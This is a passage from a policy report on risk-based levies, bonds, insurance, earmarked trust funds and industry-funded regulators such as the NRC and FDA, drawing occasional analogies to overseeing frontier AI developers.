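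Large banks were harder to rate than small ones because so few had failed. FDIC staff used their judgment to rank these banks by their condition at the end of 2009, putting those that had failed or needed major government help at the bottom. They then chose the financial measures that would have best predicted that ranking. The resulting scorecard probably missed much of the danger at Silicon Valley Bank, even though regulators had quarterly accounts and examiners on site. Rating frontier AI developers would be more like rating large banks than small ones because there are only a few developers, but a regulator would have no past AI catastrophes to check its judgment against.

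## Whether the levies changed behavior

Charging riskier banks more makes them safer only if they respond to the charge. Most of the levies on chemicals, oil, electricity and coal were flat. In theory, a flat charge can itself reduce harm only by raising prices enough to shrink the industry, so it would have to be large.

### How large the flat levies are

The effect of a levy on sales depends on how much it adds to the price and how strongly customers react:

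fall in sales ≈ (levy ÷ price) × elasticity

Producers sell much of their chlorine under private contracts, so it has no single market price. The current Superfund tax of $5.40 a ton is 1.8 percent of the price at $300 a ton and 0.9 percent at $600. If producers pass on the whole tax and each 1 percent rise in price reduces sales by 0.5 percent (an elasticity of 0.5), sales fall by between 0.5 and 0.9 percent.

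The 9-cent oil spill tax was smaller still, at 0.15 percent of the price of oil at $60 a barrel and 0.09 percent at $100. The price of crude often moves by more than 9 cents in a day. Even with an elasticity of 0.3, which is high for oil in the short run, the tax would have cut sales by at most one barrel in about 2,200. If spills fell in proportion, an industry with 100 spills a year would have one fewer about every 22 years.

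A researcher could not detect an effect that small because many other factors also change the number of spills. The useful evidence comes from charges that were larger or that differed between similar firms.

### Taxes on waste

In 1989, 30 states taxed hazardous waste when firms produced it or sent it away for disposal. A factory that buried a ton of solvent waste owed $170 in California and 50 cents in Wisconsin. *The Effects of Hazardous Waste Taxes on Generation and Disposal* (Sigman 1992) uses these differences in rates to study factories that clean metal parts with chlorinated solvents. It draws on about 12,000 reports that the factories filed with the EPA for 1987 through 1989.

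The taxes reduced total solvent waste by only about 5 percent, or about 2 percent in a simpler version of the estimate. The taxes were too small to do much more, since incinerating a ton cost about $670 and the average state tax on incineration was $5. Factories seemed very sensitive to disposal costs, cutting their waste by roughly 4 to 7 percent for each 1 percent increase, but most of these estimates were too imprecise to rule out the possibility that costs had no effect.

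The taxes had more influence on where the waste went. The average tax on burying waste was $13 a ton, about 10 percent of the cost. Some small factories could still legally use landfills, and they sent about 5 percent of their shipments there, compared with the 8 percent or so that Sigman estimated they would have sent without the taxes. A national tax of $45 a ton on land disposal would have cut the share to less than 3 percent. But a proposal to charge $16 for land disposal and $4 for incineration would have barely changed the share, partly because it also taxed incineration, the safer alternative.

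The landfill result holds only when the analysis treats California as a special case, because the state had the highest tax and still buried a lot of waste. The data also cover only legal disposal, so a factory that began dumping its waste in secret would appear to have reduced it. New York police who posed as illegal dumpers found customers at an average of $40 a drum, when legal disposal cost $568. *The Effects of Hazardous Waste Taxes on Waste Generation and Disposal* (Sigman, 1996), the published version of the study, added data for 1990 and again suggested that the amount of waste might respond strongly to the cost of incineration.

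### Leaking fuel tanks

Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly gas stations, to have $1 million of coverage for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide it. Owners in states with such funds typically paid about $100 a year per tank, however old or rusty the tank was, and fuel taxes supplied most of the funds' money. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

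Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 1997, covering three new fiberglass tanks cost between $825 and $1,350 a year. For three bare steel tanks from 1975, one insurer charged $3,800, another charged $5,610 and a third refused to cover them. A price list from 2004 implies that an owner who chose a double-walled tank over a single-walled one would save more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. The double-walled tank cost at most about $3,000 more.

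Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared the three states from 1990 through 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks:

| State | Coverage from mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
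| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's leak rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 facilities more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. Over eight years this meant about 3,200 fewer leaks, which would have cost some $400 million to clean up. Stations closed at nearly the same rate in both states, so closures alone don't explain Michigan's greater improvement. Either Michigan owners installed and maintained better equipment, or the Michigan stations that closed were the ones most likely to leak.

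The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. Michigan started with the highest leak rate, so its rate had the most room to fall. If it had dropped by the same percentage as the rate in Illinois, it would have reached 3.5 leaks per 100 facilities. By that comparison, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks rather than 3,200. Something else in Michigan may also have changed around 1995. The study's margins of error account for mistakes in the records but not for this possibility, and a single state's switch cannot rule it out.

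Owners might also have hidden leaks from their insurers to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the state inspected 30 to 40 percent of tanks each year and the penalty for hiding a leak was $11,000 a day. Buyers of gas stations also routinely tested the soil.

Even an effect of 2,000 leaks is much larger than a flat levy of ordinary size could produce. However, insurance brought several changes at once. Owners had to pay the first $5,000 or $10,000 of each claim, and some could not get coverage for their worst tanks. Risk-based premiums were probably important, but the comparison does not show how much they contributed on their own.

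Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argued that insurance can work where fines fail, because a small gas station can escape a fine by declaring bankruptcy, whereas an insurance premium is due before any leak occurs.

### Two sets of premiums for similar banks

An oddity in the law allowed a cleaner test of risk-based premiums. In the mid-1990s the FDIC ran one insurance fund for most banks and another for most savings institutions. The bank fund reached its legal target first, in May 1995, and the FDIC cut its members' premiums. Members of the savings fund kept paying the old rates for another six quarters. For 1996 the rates, in basis points of deposits, were:

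| Fund | Safest members | Riskiest members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank fund | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| Savings fund | 23 | 31 | 8 |

Moving from the riskiest category to the safest could save a bank fund member with $1 billion of deposits $2.7 million a year, but a savings fund member of the same size only $800,000. *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard* (Shoukry, 2024) found that risky members of the bank fund were more likely than those of the savings fund to move into a cheaper category, and safe members were less likely to slip into a more expensive one. These differences appeared mainly during the six quarters or just before them, when banks could anticipate the change.

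Shoukry compared 565 savings fund members, which paid the higher charge, with 539 similar members of the bank fund. The savings fund members replaced some deposits with loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which carried no premium. They also held less cash and increased their lending faster, apparently to earn back what they were paying. Their return on assets still fell by about a fifth relative to the other group. A high charge that varied little with risk therefore seems to have encouraged some kinds of risk, while a steeper scale discouraged it.

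Some institutions used a loophole to lower their levies without reducing risk. Home Savings of America sold more than $8 billion of deposits in 1995. Because the rules used different formulas for buyers and sellers, its deposits in the savings fund fell by about $7 billion, while the buyer's rose by only about $3 billion. A $7 billion reduction saved a seller about $16 million a year.

Shoukry's study is the best evidence on risk-based deposit premiums, but it covers a short period, and fewer than one institution in ten was outside the safest category. It also measures safety by capital and examination ratings, which determine the premium, so banks may have improved their ratings without becoming much less likely to fail.

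European bank levies suggest that charging for only one part of a risk can increase another. After the 2008 crisis, many countries, including Britain, taxed bank borrowing. *Can taxes tame the banks?* (Devereux, Johannesen and Vella, 2019) found that banks subject to the levies relied more on equity but also bought riskier assets. Any fall in total risk was concentrated among banks that posed little threat to the financial system. An earlier version of the paper (2013) found that, for banks with little capital, the riskier assets exactly offset the safer funding. European regulators were also demanding more capital in these years, which makes the rise in equity harder to attribute to the levies. Those rules are a less likely explanation for the shift into riskier assets, because they generally required more capital for such assets.

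### Bonds for Texas oil and gas wells

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it, but a small operator could go bankrupt and leave the well to the state. A 2001 Texas law required every operator to post a bond or similar security. Starting in March 2002, the requirement applied to each operator when it renewed its annual license. The state had already assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose when it took effect for them.

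*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) found that the rule substantially improved small firms' environmental record and reduced their production. Most of that production moved to larger firms with better records. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the price of coverage depended on an operator's finances and safety history, so operators had money at stake and paid prices that partly reflected their risk.

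Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that 28 percent of the smallest fifth of firms left the industry in the year the bonding requirement took effect, up from 16.5 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at about 7 percent. Output at the smaller firms fell by about 5 percent when they became bonded, but did not drop measurably at license renewal in other years. Departing firms left behind about 16 unplugged wells a month before the requirement and about three a month afterward. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23 percent.

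The timing of license renewals makes the results for output and departures fairly convincing. The fall in abandoned wells is less certain because it rests on comparing the years before and after the rule. Oil prices rose over the same period, which made old wells worth keeping. Large firms faced the same prices, but their violations of water protection rules did not fall, so prices probably do not explain the whole improvement. Part of the improvement came from the worst operators leaving rather than becoming more careful. Their departure still protected the groundwater, but losing small firms would be less welcome in an industry where they were no more dangerous than large ones.

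The rule did not end the problem. By 2021, Texas and New Mexico had identified about 7,000 abandoned wells that would cost an estimated $335 million to plug (Pulitzer Center, 2021). In *Managing Environmental Liability*, Ho found that in 11 of 13 states, the required bonds would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. In 2025 the Texas legislature passed another bill to make companies take more responsibility for inactive wells (Marketplace, *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells*, 2025).

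### Passing the liability to someone else

A company can also sell an old well to a buyer that is unlikely to pay for plugging it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a 2026 working paper by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), covers wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8 percent changed operators in a typical year, and wells that earned little were the most likely to be sold. Five years after a sale, nonproducing wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than wells that had not changed hands, according to NBER's summary of the paper, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Wells sold to small firms were especially unlikely to be plugged.

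Some of these sales made economic sense. A small firm with lower costs can keep a weak well running longer, and the wells that small firms bought were more likely to stay in production. Owners may also have sold the wells that were hardest to plug, which would make the sales look worse than they were. But plugging usually costs $20,000 to $180,000, so a seller can save a lot of money by selling to a buyer that will never pay for it.

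A parent company can shield itself from liability for a polluting plant by putting the plant in a subsidiary. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that parents had more protection from their subsidiaries' Superfund liabilities than some lower courts had allowed. The ruling changed the law only in the regions those courts covered. Akey and Appel, in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants there with plants elsewhere and found that the extra protection raised subsidiaries' toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent. The subsidiaries spent less on pollution control, and Akey and Appel found no evidence that they increased production. The rise in emissions came mostly from financially weaker subsidiaries, as one would expect from the judgment-proof problem.

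The estimate was 10 percent in a 2018 draft by Akey and Appel, so its exact size depends somewhat on the method. Industries in the affected regions could also have been changing for other reasons. A later study, reported by the Strategic Management Society in *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, found that each additional corporate layer was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. This correlation may not be causal, because companies may set up more layers around the plants that were already the dirtiest.

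Akey and Appel's result matters for levies because emissions changed when liability did, while no federal chemical tax was in force. The Superfund taxes had expired before the court ruled.

### Tanker spills after 1990

Large tanker spills have become rare since the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which makes the Act look like a success for the levy and the liability rules together. The table compares industry counts of spills larger than 700 metric tons with the US tax in force at the time:

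| Decade | Large spills a year, worldwide | US oil spill tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | About 25 | None |
| 1980s | About 9 | None |
| 1990s | About 8 | 5 cents a barrel through 1994 |
| 2000s | About 3 | None until 2006, then 5 to 8 cents |
| 2010s | About 2 | 8 to 9 cents, with two gaps |

The largest drop in spills came before the tax existed. Spills fell again between the 1990s and the 2000s, although the tax was suspended for more than half of those 20 years. The tax was also flat and usually fell on someone other than the shipowner, so it probably prevented almost no spills. The fund it paid for may have limited the damage from some spills.

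Double hulls fit the long decline better. When a ship runs aground, the inner hull can keep the oil in even if rocks break the outer one. Estimates for US waters suggest that a double hull reduces the oil lost in a typical tanker accident by more than half. The Act required double hulls on new tankers and phased out single-hulled ones by 2015. International rules did the same elsewhere, and governments sped them up after large spills off France in 1999 and Spain in 2002. Since the fleet changed gradually, the benefits should have arrived gradually too.

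US liability rules changed at once. By the Coast Guard's count, tankers spilled about 5 million gallons in US waters in 1990 and only about 100,000 gallons in 1991, when few tankers could have been rebuilt or replaced. This is some evidence that owners became more careful once gross negligence or breaking a safety rule could remove the limit on their liability. But one tanker that burned off Texas spilled most of the oil in 1990, so much of the drop may have been luck. The Exxon Valdez disaster had also frightened shipowners and oil companies, which may have made them more careful regardless of the law.

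The Act also made owners prove in advance that they could pay up to their liability limits, and inspections of foreign ships became stricter during the 1990s. So much changed within a few years that nobody can separate the effects precisely. Double hulls and better inspection probably explain most of the decline since 1990, and liability probably contributed in US waters.

### Which features go with greater care

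The best evidence of changed behavior comes from risk-based pricing and from requiring firms to put up money before an accident. The leak rate fell when Michigan's tank owners could lower their premiums by buying better tanks, and Texas operators left fewer unplugged wells once they had to post bonds. The evidence for taxing the harm itself is weaker, since Sigman's result for landfills depends on how one treats California. These studies do not directly test a flat levy on inputs, so the argument that such a levy has no noticeable effect rests on theory and on the size of the charges.

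It is harder to say which feature matters most, because the Texas bonds and Michigan's insurance each combined risk-based prices with a requirement that firms arrange coverage in advance. Only Shoukry's comparison comes close to isolating the effect of price, and it measures ratings instead of failures. Private insurers and surety companies could also refuse customers, which is hard for a government fund that covers everyone.

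Most of these studies also concern harms common enough to count. Michigan had about 1,700 leaks a year before it switched to private insurance, so a fall of a fifth was easy to see. If an industry averaged one serious accident a year and a levy prevented a fifth of them, researchers would need roughly 180 years of records from before the levy and another 180 from after it to distinguish the improvement from chance. With one accident a decade, they would need roughly 1,800 years of records from each period.

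For rare disasters, a regulator would have to judge a levy by whether firms took more precautions. That works well for fuel tanks, because engineers know that double-walled tanks leak less. It works less well when it is unclear how much a precaution helps prevent accidents, because firms may improve whatever the regulator measures without reducing the danger much.

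## How earmarked money is diverted or left unspent

A levy that does not make firms more careful can still be worth charging if the money pays for cleanup or compensation. But some funds have built up large balances while the work they were meant to fund went undone, and some have paid for other things. After the Superfund taxes resumed, Congress cut the program's ordinary budget. Federal accounting practices make all of this easier.

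### What a trust fund balance is

When a coal company pays its mine reclamation fee, the Treasury credits the mine fund with a security of the same value and spends the cash on other programs. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, a fiscal policy group, explains that the Treasury therefore borrows less from the public. When the government later spends the balance on a cleanup, the Treasury has to raise the cash again.

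| Event | Mine fund's balance | Federal deficit that year |
|---|---|---|
| A company pays a $100 fee | Rises by $100 | $100 smaller |
| The Treasury credits $4 of interest | Rises by $4 | No change |
| The government spends $100 on a cleanup | Falls by $100 | $100 larger |

A levy reduces the reported deficit as long as the money goes unspent. In the 2025 fiscal year, federal trust funds took in $96.3 billion more than they paid out, according to the White House. The rest of the government ran a deficit of $1,871.0 billion, so the official deficit was $1,774.7 billion. But the trust funds' income included $194.6 billion of interest from the Treasury, a payment from one part of the government to another. Without it, they would have run a deficit of $98.3 billion.

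An agency can spend a fund's balance only if a law gives it budget authority, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Balances of Budget Authority* (2026). Social Security and most other trust fund programs have permanent authority. For many years the mine fund did not, so Congress had to appropriate its money annually. Each appropriations subcommittee has a limit on its total spending, so money for old mines counted against the same limit as money for national parks, even though coal companies had already paid into the mine fund.

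### Balances that grew while work waited

In the 2000 fiscal year the mine fund received $274 million, not counting interest, and Congress released $196 million for the program, according to OSMRE's *Summary Status of Abandoned Mine Reclamation Funding Since 1978*. The difference of $78 million was tiny in a federal budget of about $1.8 trillion, so legislators probably did not withhold it to improve the deficit. The subcommittee's spending limit is a likelier reason. Small gaps like this one added up:

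| End of fiscal year | Mine fund's unappropriated balance |
|---|---|
| 1999 | $1.4 billion |
| 2004 | $1.7 billion |
| 2018 | $2.3 billion |
| 2025 | $2.9 billion |

The 2004 figure comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Abandoned Mine Land Fund Reauthorization*, the 2018 figure from a report by the U.S. House of Representatives, and the latest from OSMRE.

Congress partly fixed the problem in 2006. Since the 2008 fiscal year, most of each year's fees have gone to the states automatically the following year, though Congress phased in the full amounts over four years. Congress paid the states their share of the old balance from general revenue, mostly between 2008 and 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Abandoned Mine Reclamation Fund*. This cost taxpayers no more at the time than redeeming the fund's securities would have, but it left the old fees in the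 fund, and Congress still had to release them before they could be spent. Bills in 2019 would have spent $1 billion of the balance over five years, but they did not pass.

At the end of November 2025 the balance was $3.0 billion, according to OSMRE's *Fiscal Year 2026 Grant Distribution* (2026). The whole balance would cover about 22 percent of the $13.8 billion of cleanup work that still lacks funding.

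The Harbor Maintenance Trust Fund left even more money unspent. Importers and domestic shippers pay a tax of 0.125 percent of the value of their cargo, or $125 on $100,000 of goods, and the Army Corps of Engineers uses the money to dredge harbors. The tax is a charge for a service, not a hazard levy, but the accounting is the same. In the early 2010s Congress spent little more than half of what the fund took in each year. By 2020 the balance was about $9.3 billion, although the Corps estimated that the busiest harbors had their full authorized depth and width only about a third of the time.

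Two laws passed in 2020 let Congress spend an amount based on the tax's recent receipts without counting it against the budget caps. The laws also let Congress draw down the balance left from earlier years, starting with $500 million in 2021 and rising to $1.5 billion a year by 2030.

The Vaccine Injury Compensation Trust Fund compensates people injured by vaccines. Manufacturers pay 75 cents a dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, or $2.25 for a measles, mumps and rubella shot. The fund has an unspent balance of more than $4 billion, enough for about 20 years of awards at roughly $200 million a year.

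The rules for awards limit these payments more than the budget does, because Congress provides whatever money the awards require. The 1986 law that created the program capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000. The cap would be about $730,000 if it had kept up with inflation. Congress also allowed only eight special masters, the officials who decide the cases, and claimants often wait years for a decision.

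Some of the vaccine balance is a sensible reserve, since one badly made vaccine could produce thousands of claims. The same is true of the oil spill fund's $9.6 billion. The mine fund's balance can't be justified this way, because the states have already listed the shafts and cliffs that need work.

### The waste fee's two sets of rules

Budget rules treated the nuclear waste fee separately from the spending it was supposed to pay for. The fee's $750 million a year counted as automatic income, which reduced the deficit whatever Congress did. Spending from the waste fund counted against annual spending limits, so if the energy and water subcommittee wanted another $100 million for Yucca Mountain, it had to take that amount from something else, such as dams or research laboratories.

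Congress could have counted the fee against the program's spending, so that $750 million in fees would have allowed $750 million of work without using up the subcommittee's spending limit. But budget forecasts already counted the fee as deficit reduction. Moving it would have made the rest of the budget look $750 million worse every year, and under pay-as-you-go rules Congress might have had to find equal savings elsewhere. Cutting the fee raised the same problem for Congress, but the federal court that ordered an end to the fee in 2013 did not have to find offsetting savings.

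These rules probably delayed the repository less than Nevada's opposition did. They would have mattered more if construction had started, because it would probably have required more than $1 billion in some years, far more than Congress ever gave the program in a single year. The rules still matter because spending the $51.4 billion in the waste fund would add that amount to federal deficits, just as if the utilities had never paid.

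### Mine fund interest for retired miners

In 1992 Congress directed the mine fund's interest to health plans for retired members of the United Mine Workers of America, because many of their former employers had gone out of business. The transfers began in the 1996 fiscal year and have since totaled more than $2.3 billion. In 2025 the plans received $400.5 million of interest, according to OSMRE. Coal companies paid only $82.1 million in fees that year. States received $88.7 million in cleanup grants from the fee program, though they also got much larger grants under the 2021 infrastructure law.

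A $400.5 million interest payment would be a return of almost 14 percent on the fund's balance from fees. Much of it presumably came from the infrastructure money, which Congress had also deposited in the fund, or from interest saved in earlier years.

According to the Congressional Research Service, none of the fees themselves go to the miners' health plans. The plans receive interest that the Treasury pays from general revenue, so the retirees are not really receiving coal companies' money. The original 1977 law did not let the fund earn interest. Critics can say that money for dangerous land is paying medical bills, but the purpose is close to the original one, since unpaid health care for miners is another cost that failed coal companies left behind. Congress also made the change openly, by passing a law.

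The union's pension plan, which people sometimes include in this complaint, cannot receive the mine fund's interest. It got $719.6 million directly from the Treasury in 2025. The fund's earnings can still affect how much the pension plan gets, because Congress capped the Treasury's combined payments to the miners' plans and certain coal states at $750 million a year, and the pension plan gets what is left after the others are paid. In 2025 the miners' plans got $724.3 million and the states got $25.7 million, which together reached the cap. If the mine fund had earned $100 million less, the Treasury would have owed the health plans $100 million more, and the pension plan would have received $100 million less.

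The transfers seem legitimate, but they give retirees a reason to want the mine fund's balance kept high, while people who live near old mines need the government to spend the money. The Congressional Research Service quotes an old observation that a trust fund "is only as secure as its beneficiaries are powerful," and the retirees have a union to speak for them.

In 2026, Congress moved $500 million from mine cleanup to wildfires and the Forest Service, which is harder to defend as part of the fund's purpose. OSMRE is spreading the loss over 11 years, at about $45 million a year. The Keystone, a Pennsylvania news outlet, reported that critics called the transfer a raid on the trust fund. Because the money came from taxpayers and not from coal fees, the transfer did not break a bargain with the companies that pay those fees, but it did break a promise to the states, which had planned cleanups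 expecting the money.

### Superfund's missing revenue

When the Superfund taxes returned, Congress counted on them to replace part of the program's ordinary funding. The taxes then raised much less than the Treasury had forecast. Bogardus and Borst (2024), in *Superfund tax shortfall*, gave the figures for each tax in the 2024 fiscal year, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) gave the totals for both years:

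| | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical taxes, 2024 | $1.7 billion | $0.47 billion |
| Oil tax, 2024 | $0.86 billion | $0.73 billion |
| Both, 2024 | $2.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Both, 2025 | $2.17 billion | $1.6 billion |

The oil tax raised fairly close to its forecast, but the chemical taxes raised only 28 percent of theirs. The Treasury said such forecasting errors are common with new taxes. Trade groups said their members were struggling with unfinished IRS rules, and one suggested that importers might have stopped buying some products to avoid the paperwork.

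Meanwhile, Superfund's ordinary appropriation fell to about $538 million in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. Before the taxes returned, it had been between $1.0 billion and $1.2 billion, depending on the source. The cut offset roughly 40 to 55 percent of the $1.2 billion that the taxes raised in 2024. The program still had more money than before, about $1.7 billion, but it would have had $3.0 billion if the taxes had raised as much as forecast.

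For 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut the appropriation again, to $282.8 million, and to fund long-term cleanups entirely from the taxes. Representative Frank Pallone, who spent years trying to bring the taxes back, told Bogardus and Borst that the taxes were supposed to supplement the program's funding, not sustain it.

Susan Bodine, who ran EPA's waste office under President George W. Bush, was not worried about the shortfall. The White House expected the program's uncommitted balance to grow from $5.5 billion to $6 billion in 2025, and Bodine thought Congress was more likely to criticize EPA for not spending what it had. Her point is fair in the near term, although EPA can use some of its Superfund money, such as settlements with polluters, only at particular sites. The larger risk comes after the chemical taxes expire at the end of 2031, when Congress would have to restore funding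 that it has since given to other programs.

Using a levy to replace general revenue is a failure if lawmakers promised additional cleanup. But if the aim is to make industry pay instead of taxpayers, as many supporters of the Superfund taxes wanted, a smaller appropriation is partly the intended result.

### Remedies and their price

An advantage of annual appropriations is that elected legislators can move money when priorities change. Moving money from old mines to firefighting looks like a raid to people in Pennsylvania, but it may seem sensible to people in a town threatened by wildfire. Each way of protecting earmarked money gives up some of that flexibility.

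The simplest protection is automatic spending authority, which lets an agency spend levy money without a new vote in Congress. The mine fund has it for annual grants, the oil spill fund has it for emergencies, and since 2023 EPA has had it for Superfund taxes, which it can spend the year after they are collected. This gets money out quickly, but the spending follows the formula Congress wrote, even a poor one, until Congress passes another law. Automatic budget cuts can still apply, and they reduced Alabama's 2026 mine grant from $3 million to $2.83 million. Congress can also still cut a program's other funding, as it did with Superfund.

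Congress gave up less control in the harbor reform. It still votes on harbor spending every year, but it no longer has to cut other programs to release the tax money. The reform's weakness is that Congress can still choose not to spend the money.

An independent corporation would take the annual spending decision away from Congress. The FDIC already works much like this, since it can pay depositors without an appropriation. In 2012 a presidential commission on nuclear waste recommended a federal corporation with direct access to the waste fee, but Congress never created one. The corporation's board would have chosen contractors and negotiated with possible host communities, and Congress would have lost its easiest way to stop a bad plan, which is to refuse the money.

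An external trust, like those for decommissioning American reactors, protects the money best. Payments into the trust do not reduce the federal deficit and withdrawals do not increase it, so legislators gain nothing by leaving the money unspent. The trust can also hold assets other than government debt. The White House calls the railroad retirement trust a rare example of a federal trust fund that may buy shares. However, an external trust can lose money in a bad market, and legislators cannot easily move a surplus to a more urgent need.

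Finally, the law can stop a fee when the fund reaches a target. The oil spill tax originally stopped whenever the fund held more than $1 billion. Congress raised that threshold to $2.7 billion in 2005 and removed it in 2008. A target prevents the government from collecting money it has no plan to use, and legislators keep control because they choose the number. But while the fee is off, new companies join without paying, as new banks did after 1996, and a risk-based fee no longer rewards caution. A target also works only for a reserve against accidents. The mine fund has never held enough to finish its work, so stopping the fee early would have left more mines unrepaired.

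## Industry fees that pay for the regulator

A levy can also pay for the inspectors and engineers who oversee an industry, but regulators may be too lenient with the companies that pay their salaries.

Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator puts the interests of the industry it oversees ahead of the public's. This can happen without any fee, since regulators rely on companies for technical information and some of their staff hope to work for those companies later. But fees could make it more likely. Companies may bargain over the agency's budget or trade money for faster decisions, and where they can choose their regulator, they may choose to pay fees to a more lenient one.

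### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget

The NRC must recover about 100 percent of its annual budget from the companies it regulates, apart from certain excluded costs, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). For the 2026 fiscal year, fees were due to cover $818.8 million of a $971.5 million budget, or 84 percent, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*. Companies pay service fees, mostly by the hour, for work on their own applications and inspections. Annual fees, which come mainly from operating reactors, make up the rest:

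annual fees = budget − excluded costs − service fees

$971.5 million − $152.6 million − $188.2 million ≈ $631 million

This formula protects the agency from pressure by any one company. If a utility closes a reactor, the NRC collects more from the other owners. If a review takes longer than expected, the applicant pays more and the operating reactors pay less, so the NRC gains nothing overall by being slow.

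The nuclear industry as a whole has a reason to want the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to have a small budget, and Congress decides how large that budget is. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that funds the NRC, threatened to cut its budget by about a third unless it changed how it regulated, as he later recounted in his book *A Brighter Tomorrow*. The NRC cut staff and adopted a new inspection system that concentrated on the equipment most important to safety. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the plant postpone an inspection largely to spare its owner the cost of an early shutdown.

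Fees were probably not the main cause of this apparent capture. A tax-funded NRC would have faced the same senator and plant owner. The fees mattered mostly because utilities stood to save nearly every dollar that Congress cut from the NRC's budget. In 2019 Congress protected utilities further by capping the annual fee for an operating reactor at its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation.

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 made reviews cheaper for companies developing new kinds of reactors. For certain work they now pay $154 an hour instead of $337, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. If all of a 50,000-hour review qualified, the applicant would pay $7.7 million instead of $16.9 million. Taxpayers cover at least part of the difference, because the NRC does not recover overhead costs linked to the discount through fees. Its 2026 budget request excluded $19.6 million of these costs from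 fee recovery. The Act also excludes the cost of reviewing early site permits for demonstration reactors at Department of Energy or critical national security sites, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). These discounts help start-ups that have no revenue yet, but they depend on the reactor's type and location, not its safety.

In June 2026 the NRC also put fixed caps on its service fees, as a 2025 executive order had directed. The caps were meant to enforce deadlines, including an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor. Once an applicant's fees reach the cap, the NRC can't bill the applicant for further questions.

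### Deadlines for drug reviews

Drug companies have paid for faster reviews since 1992. At the time, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took more than two years to review a new drug, and both patients and companies wanted quicker decisions. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and the agency aims to decide 90 percent of applications on time. The target for a standard application was originally 12 months and later became 10, while the target for a high-priority drug is 6. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million.

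Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry beforehand. Fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's drug program, so the agency has a strong reason to meet the deadlines. Unlike Superfund, the law makes it harder for Congress to replace tax money with fees, because the FDA can collect them only if Congress keeps general funding above a set level.

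*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals clustered in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8.

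FDA staff replied in the same journal that the paper's data contained errors and that their own analysis found no significant difference. Carpenter and colleagues defended their conclusion, and *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) again linked approvals just before a deadline to safety problems. If the link arose only because difficult drugs take longer to review, drugs approved after the deadline should have had at least as many safety problems, and the comparison group included those drugs.

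The program may have saved lives overall, even if haste let some dangerous drugs through. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that quicker access was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew. The comparison is rough because the whole range depends on converting economic gains into years of life.

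The deadlines probably caused more of the haste than the fees did. A tax-funded agency with the same deadlines would also have rushed, and the fees at least paid for more reviewers. A drug is also not approved just because its reviewers miss a deadline. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a weaker rule for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal center that evaluates advanced models. Khan (2026) pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the proposal would let developers release a model if CAISI had not finished evaluating it in time. A developer would then gain from a slow or understaffed evaluator, whereas a drug company has to wait.

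### Banks that could choose their regulator

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) regulated savings and loan associations from 1989, and the fees they paid funded it entirely. An association could change regulators by converting to another kind of bank, and other banks could come under OTS by converting to savings associations. Countrywide, the largest mortgage lender in the United States, moved its bank to OTS in March 2007.

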